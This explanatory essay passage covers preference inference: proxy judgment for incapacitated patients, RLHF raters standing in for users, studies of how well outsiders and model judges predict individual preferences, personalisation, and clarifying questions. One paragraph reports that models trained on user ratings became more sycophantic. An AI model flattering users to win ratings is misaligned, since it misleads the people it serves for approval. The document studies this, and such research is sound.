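Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They think people already share many of these, since we often agree on when someone is acting against their own interests. For example, assuming that people don't systematically defeat their own aims rules out the second explanation of the mother's refusal. But it doesn't rule out a more realistic alternative, in which she wants to live, but fear distorts this one choice.

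Researchers in this field often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption works badly when mistakes go in one direction. For example, many Swiss adults overestimated how often people survive resuscitation. A model that assumed only random mistakes would overestimate how much they valued resuscitation.

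*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work on the effects of wrong assumptions about how people make mistakes. One study proved that such assumptions almost always lead to wrong conclusions about what people want. Another found that, in some settings, even a tiny error in the assumption can cause an enormous error in the conclusion.

Inference is easier if we already know part of the answer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes studies of games in which economists could safely assume that a player who is serving wants to win. The player's choices then reveal what they believe about their chances. Economists can also assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer what they want. They still have to fix the value of some options in advance, because many different reward functions lead to the same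 behaviour even when we know how people choose, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) proves, for one class of economic models, that researchers can recover people's preferences even if their beliefs are moderately wrong. It found no way to do so if the beliefs could be anything. A doctor who wants to know what a patient values should therefore first find out what the patient believes about her illness.

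Schwarzer and colleagues use something like a calibration sample. They collect examples of behaviour whose goal they already know, and train a model to infer the goal from the behaviour. The model can learn from very clumsy behaviour without anyone specifying the mistakes. In simulated robot tasks, it worked about as well as the behaviour allowed. But the new behaviour has to come from the same kind of people and situations as the examples. Such examples would also be hard to collect for medical decisions, because nobody can know a patient's values independently the way a researcher knows the goal of a robot task. The closest substitute would be what patients say after careful thought, but treating that as the truth is itself a normative assumption.

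Researchers can also specify in advance which mistakes are possible. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this for language models that played games about sharing resources. Their model estimated preferences together with short-sighted planning, random lapses and a habit of repeating earlier moves. It predicted new choices better than a version that assumed perfect planning. This is some evidence that the listed mistakes are real, but it doesn't prove that their model separated preferences from mistakes correctly, since a different division could predict the same choices.

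The last option is to intervene instead of only observing. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a biased and an unbiased user of an AI system can look identical to a passive observer, and proposes changing the situation to tell them apart. Doctors can do something similar by telling a patient how often people survive resuscitation and asking her again whether she wants it. If her answer changes, her first answer probably depended on a false belief. Preferring the second answer still assumes that informed choices are a better guide to her values, but few patients would object to that assumption.

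### People who have never been able to say what they want

For most incapacitated patients, there is at least indirect evidence of what they would want. The woman with the stroke used to talk to her family, and people much like her can still answer questions. But some people, such as a man born with a profound intellectual disability, have never been able to tell anyone what they want. Nobody can check his mother's prediction against anything he has said. People in any calibration sample would differ from him in their ability to form and express a view about treatment, and that difference may well affect how often a proxy is wrong.

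His mother may have cared for him for 30 years and may understand him far better than most relatives understand a talkative parent. Or she may have formed a mistaken picture of him that he has never been able to contradict. A correction based on other families can't show which is true. Asking his father, his sister and his care workers may not help much either. They probably learned to interpret him partly from his mother, so they could all agree and be wrong.

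His behaviour is evidence, but someone has to interpret it. If he turns away when a nurse approaches with a feeding tube, he may be in pain, dislike the nurse or want the feeding to stop. A doctor would ask most patients which it was.

Researchers could still check some of his mother's predictions by counting how often she is right about which of two foods he will reach for, or whether he will become calmer when his sister visits. His carers could also change one thing at a time, such as the nurse or the pain relief. If he stops turning away after a painkiller, pain was the more likely reason. People with similar disabilities who can communicate a little would make a better calibration sample than the general public, although they would still differ from him in that ability.

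These checks measure what he likes and dislikes now. They can't show whether he would accept months on a ventilator to live longer, and he may have no preference about that. Substituted judgment gives little guidance here, because a version of him who could weigh that choice would be a very different person. Under the best interests standard, his carers can use what they know about his comfort and distress. But they still rely on a proxy to judge how much a treatment distresses him, and he can't tell them if they are wrong.

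## What AI systems learn when other people judge for the user

Most people who use an AI system can say what they want, but developers train these systems largely on other people's judgments. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

1. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
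2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. Developers train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

Reward models commonly use the same formula as the simulated kidney choices. Under this formula, an answer that scores one point more than another wins 73% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer a direct answer and 40% prefer one with caveats, the direct answer scores about 0.4 points more. The third step then pushes the language model towards direct answers for everyone, so a preference that 60% of raters hold can determine nearly all of the system's answers.

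The rater is often a paid worker who didn't write the request and won't use the answer. She is a proxy for the user, much as the son is a proxy for his mother. The instructions she receives also matter, because she can either choose the answer she prefers or predict which one the user would prefer. In the earlier experiments with gambles, people gave much more weight to the other person's wishes when they predicted than when they chose.

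### Can outsiders tell what someone feels or wants?

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outside raters' labels with people's own, though for emotions rather than preferences. In the study, 123 American social media users submitted a total of 729 of their own posts and said which emotions each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, three who shared the poster's age group, gender and race and three who differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

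| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that the author also chose | Share of the author's labels they found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

When an outsider named an emotion, the writer had chosen it little more than a third of the time. The language models identified more of the emotions the writers had chosen than people did, but the emotions they named were no more likely to be correct. Part of the models' advantage may come from how Li and colleagues combined the answers, since a majority vote drops any emotion that only one of three raters noticed.

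This test was hard. Many of the 27 emotions overlap, and some posts gave raters little information. One post introduced a pet dove and included a smiley face. Its author labelled it with love, excitement and optimism, so a rater who chose "joy" would have got no credit. Some authors also seem to have labelled their posts carelessly, which limits how accurate raters could be.

Developers often check raters against each other instead of against the user. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed 47% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. Two language models acting as judges agreed with these people 59% of the time on average. These figures don't measure how often the people or the models were right about the user.

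In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested personalised systems on real people instead of invented ones. Language models inferred facts about 50 people from their past conversations with a chatbot, then used these facts to tailor new answers. Human raters found the tailored answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges scored the tailored answers too highly.

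But these human raters were also outsiders. When a model concluded, for example, that someone was learning French because she had once asked for a translation, they could notice that the evidence was weak, but they couldn't know whether she was learning French or whether she would have liked the tailored answer.

### Language models that stand in for the user

Two studies in 2026 compared model judges with the users themselves. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes research reports tailored to a scientist's interests, and interviewed 21 people while they used it. The users were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. The researchers then asked four language models to predict whether a user had liked or disliked a particular output.

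For each output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always predicting "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four models did significantly better than that, even though they saw six worked examples and the same material as the user. One of the two liked outputs was always the closest in style to the disliked one, which made the test harder than spotting a poor report.

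*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 530 people from 52 countries. Each person talked with four AI models, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o then ranked the models as if it were that person, using a profile of the person's demographics, values and wishes for AI. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's conversations, and in the other it had its own conversations with the models. The second row of the table is calculated from the odds of ranking each model first.

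| How the favourite of four models was predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Always naming the most popular model | about 33% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings from the same session | 69% |

GPT-4o beat the majority guess by about seven points when it read the conversations, but did no better than the majority guess when it held its own. Yet its rankings, averaged over everyone, had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the human average. A developer could therefore use simulated users to find out roughly which models people like, but would learn little about which one a particular user likes.

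More evidence about the individual can help. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model judge became up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate when shown one rater's past decisions and her reasons for them.

### When the user is the rater

Developers can avoid relying on outsiders by asking users to rate the answers they receive, but users' own ratings vary too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and repeated the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because there were only 75 comparisons. If retest agreement is 68%, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach would be between 68% and 80%, even if it learned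 only from the user's own ratings.

The answer a user prefers may also not be the one that helps her most. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 people answered multi-step questions using plans written by language models. They were about as successful with plans they liked as with plans they disliked. A reward model trained on their preferences would learn which plans look helpful. The difference between preferred and helpful plans resembles the one between substituted judgment and best interests, except that these users presumably wanted the plan that worked and misjudged which one it was.

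Flattery raises a similar problem. Kirk and colleagues found that training models on users' ratings made them more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, as scored by another language model. Users also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. The models had learned what people reward in a short conversation, but the same people might not want an assistant that agrees with them for years.

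### Do users know what drives their choices?

A developer could also ask users directly what matters to them. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 people who often handle email at work. From each of 15 pairs of imagined emails, participants chose the one they would rather have AI help them write. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered.

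On average, participants ranked urgency first, but their choices depended mainly on effort. Across the 16 emails, how strongly people wanted help correlated with effort at 0.60 and with urgency at about zero. Lai and colleagues then compared simple rules for predicting the 750 choices.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predict the more common answer | 55.2% |
| Weight the factors as participants said they did | 57.7% |
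| Weight all four factors equally | 58.9% |
| Weight the factors as participants' choices implied | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. Participants gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so they thought both mattered about equally. With only 16 emails, a measured correlation of zero is also compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5 in either direction. Urgency may have mattered in opposite ways, since people tended to want help with urgent emails if they were routine but not if they were unusual.

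The comparison of rules is also weaker than it looks. The rule based on stated priorities got only nine fewer choices right than the equal-weights rule. Its other scores imply that it gave one of the two possible answers about 95% of the time, so it was little better than always guessing the more common answer. The study gives good evidence that people underrated effort, but it doesn't show that asking them is worse than knowing nothing about them.

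*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined the same question with 1,396 people who had rated AI answers for the earlier PRISM study, from which Kirk and colleagues recruited their participants. They said how important seven qualities were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then wrote their own requests and rated up to four answers to each, so they were both users and raters.

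Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the number of names and figures in an answer as a sign that it was factual. On average, people who valued a quality more did not favor these features more in their ratings. The researchers then used other participants' ratings of how factual, safe or creative the model that wrote the answer was. By this measure, people did rate models higher when they were strong on the qualities those people valued, but only by about one point on a 100-point scale. People can know that they want factual answers without knowing which features make an answer seem factual to them.

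Length affected ratings much more, by 5.6 points for a typical difference between answers. The survey had not asked about length, but people sometimes mentioned it themselves. When people had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations, length raised their ratings less in later ones. A specific request was therefore more informative about a person's preference for length than a ranking of general qualities.

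Neither kind of statement helped much in predicting which of two new answers a person would rate higher. A model trained on everyone's ratings was right 65.8% of the time, and adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve it. The most useful personal information, which included their specific requests, added 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770. Using a better statistical model with no personal information added 1.11 points. If these raters were as inconsistent as the ten people who repeated their comparisons, the better model would still be between 1 and 13 points below the highest accuracy that their inconsistency would allow.

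### One model for everyone or one for each user

Gârbacea argues that developers should train models to learn what each user wants instead of pooling users' preferences. If a pooled model always gives direct answers, it will keep disappointing people who reasonably prefer caveats. The problem grows with the number of questions of style on which people differ. If people split 60–40 on three unrelated questions, only 22% (0.6³) are in the majority on all three.

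Pooled judgments also depend on who the raters are. A few thousand raters may shape a system that billions of people use, and Gârbacea notes that these raters are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. The system then learns what most raters want, which may differ from what most users want.

Whether personalisation improves accuracy depends on how well the system predicts each person's preference and how much people agree. Suppose its guess about an individual is right 75% of the time. Acting on that guess is more accurate than following the majority if people split 60–40, but less accurate if they split 90–10. Pooling people's preferences works well when they largely agree, and a personalised system can then lose accuracy by treating noise as an individual preference. Gârbacea's view that personalisation can help people in the minority without making the system worse for anyone else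 would be true if the system knew each person's preference.

Kirk and colleagues trained one model on the pooled ratings of people from 75 countries and another that also adapted to each person's own ratings. Two years later, the participants compared first responses from these two models, a generic model, and a model whose prompt described the user.

| Model | Share of trials in which people chose its first response |
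|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own ratings as well as others' | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Model with a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

Pooled training gained 6.5 points over the generic model, and adapting to the individual added another 3.3, though that further gain was only borderline significant. Describing the user in the prompt made people less likely to choose the response, so personalisation can hurt, although much of the drop came from the model's shorter responses. Pooling may also have done well because people's requests partly reflect who they are, so a pooled model can answer different kinds of people differently without any separate information about them.

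The small gain from personal data could mean that people mostly want the same things. The ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed support this for answer length. People generally rewarded longer answers, with an average weight on length of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, only about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal.

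But the gain could also be small because researchers had too little data on each person, typically only six conversations. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated from each half what that person rewarded. The two estimates were almost unrelated. Their simulations produced the same result even when people did differ, so six conversations were too few to learn an individual's tastes from ratings alone. The 9% who want shorter answers would benefit from personalisation, but only if the system can identify them.

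### Staying uncertain and asking

Under another proposal, a system would consider several possibilities for what a user wants, estimate how likely each one is, and ask the user a question when the answer could change what it does. Gârbacea also recommends that systems discover preferences by asking clarifying questions and offering options.

Suppose a system estimates a 70% chance that a user wants a short answer. If it writes one without asking, it will be right 70% of the time. Asking first raises that to 100% if her reply is always correct, but only to 80% if her reply matches what she would actually prefer 80% of the time, whichever length she prefers. If her reply is right less than 70% of the time, asking doesn't help, because the system should write the short answer whatever she says. The improvement must also be large enough to justify interrupting her. If the system's estimate is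 already 95%, asking can add at most five points, so it should usually ask only if a mistake would be serious.

A single reward score isn't enough for a system to decide when to ask the user which answer they prefer. Two answers can get the same score because every rater thinks they are equally good, or because half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Asking is useful only in the second case. The system therefore has to track how much raters disagree, and pooling their judgments into one score discards that information.

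Users seem willing to be asked about their preferences, but not repeatedly. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, participants in PRISM-X gave an average rating of 74 to methods that ask for their preferences and 53 to methods that infer them from things like demographics or chat history. But when Balepur and colleagues surveyed people about research tools, participants disliked follow-up questions because they had to explain their needs again for every request. One wanted the system to "know about me once then act accordingly". A system that remembered users' answers would reduce this effort, but the answers can go out of date, as an advance directive can.

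What the system asks also matters. In the experiments with couples, asking about a specific statement helped people predict their partner's response to that statement but not to others. Similarly, "Do you want a shorter answer?" is probably a better question than "How much do you value conciseness?", because the user can picture the choice. Showing her a short and a long draft might be better still, though it would take more of her time.

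Asking doesn't help if the person can't answer. A system advising the unconscious woman's doctors could be properly uncertain about whether she wants a ventilator, and be designed to give her answer more weight than any other evidence, but it would still have to rely on her son, her records and what similar patients want.

The system could also favour a choice that leaves other options open. Doctors can start a ventilator and stop it later if they learn that the patient would have refused it, but they can't reverse a death. This is a good reason to start one while someone looks for a directive or calls her sister. The reason weakens once there is nothing more to find out, because each extra day on the machine may be what she wanted to avoid.
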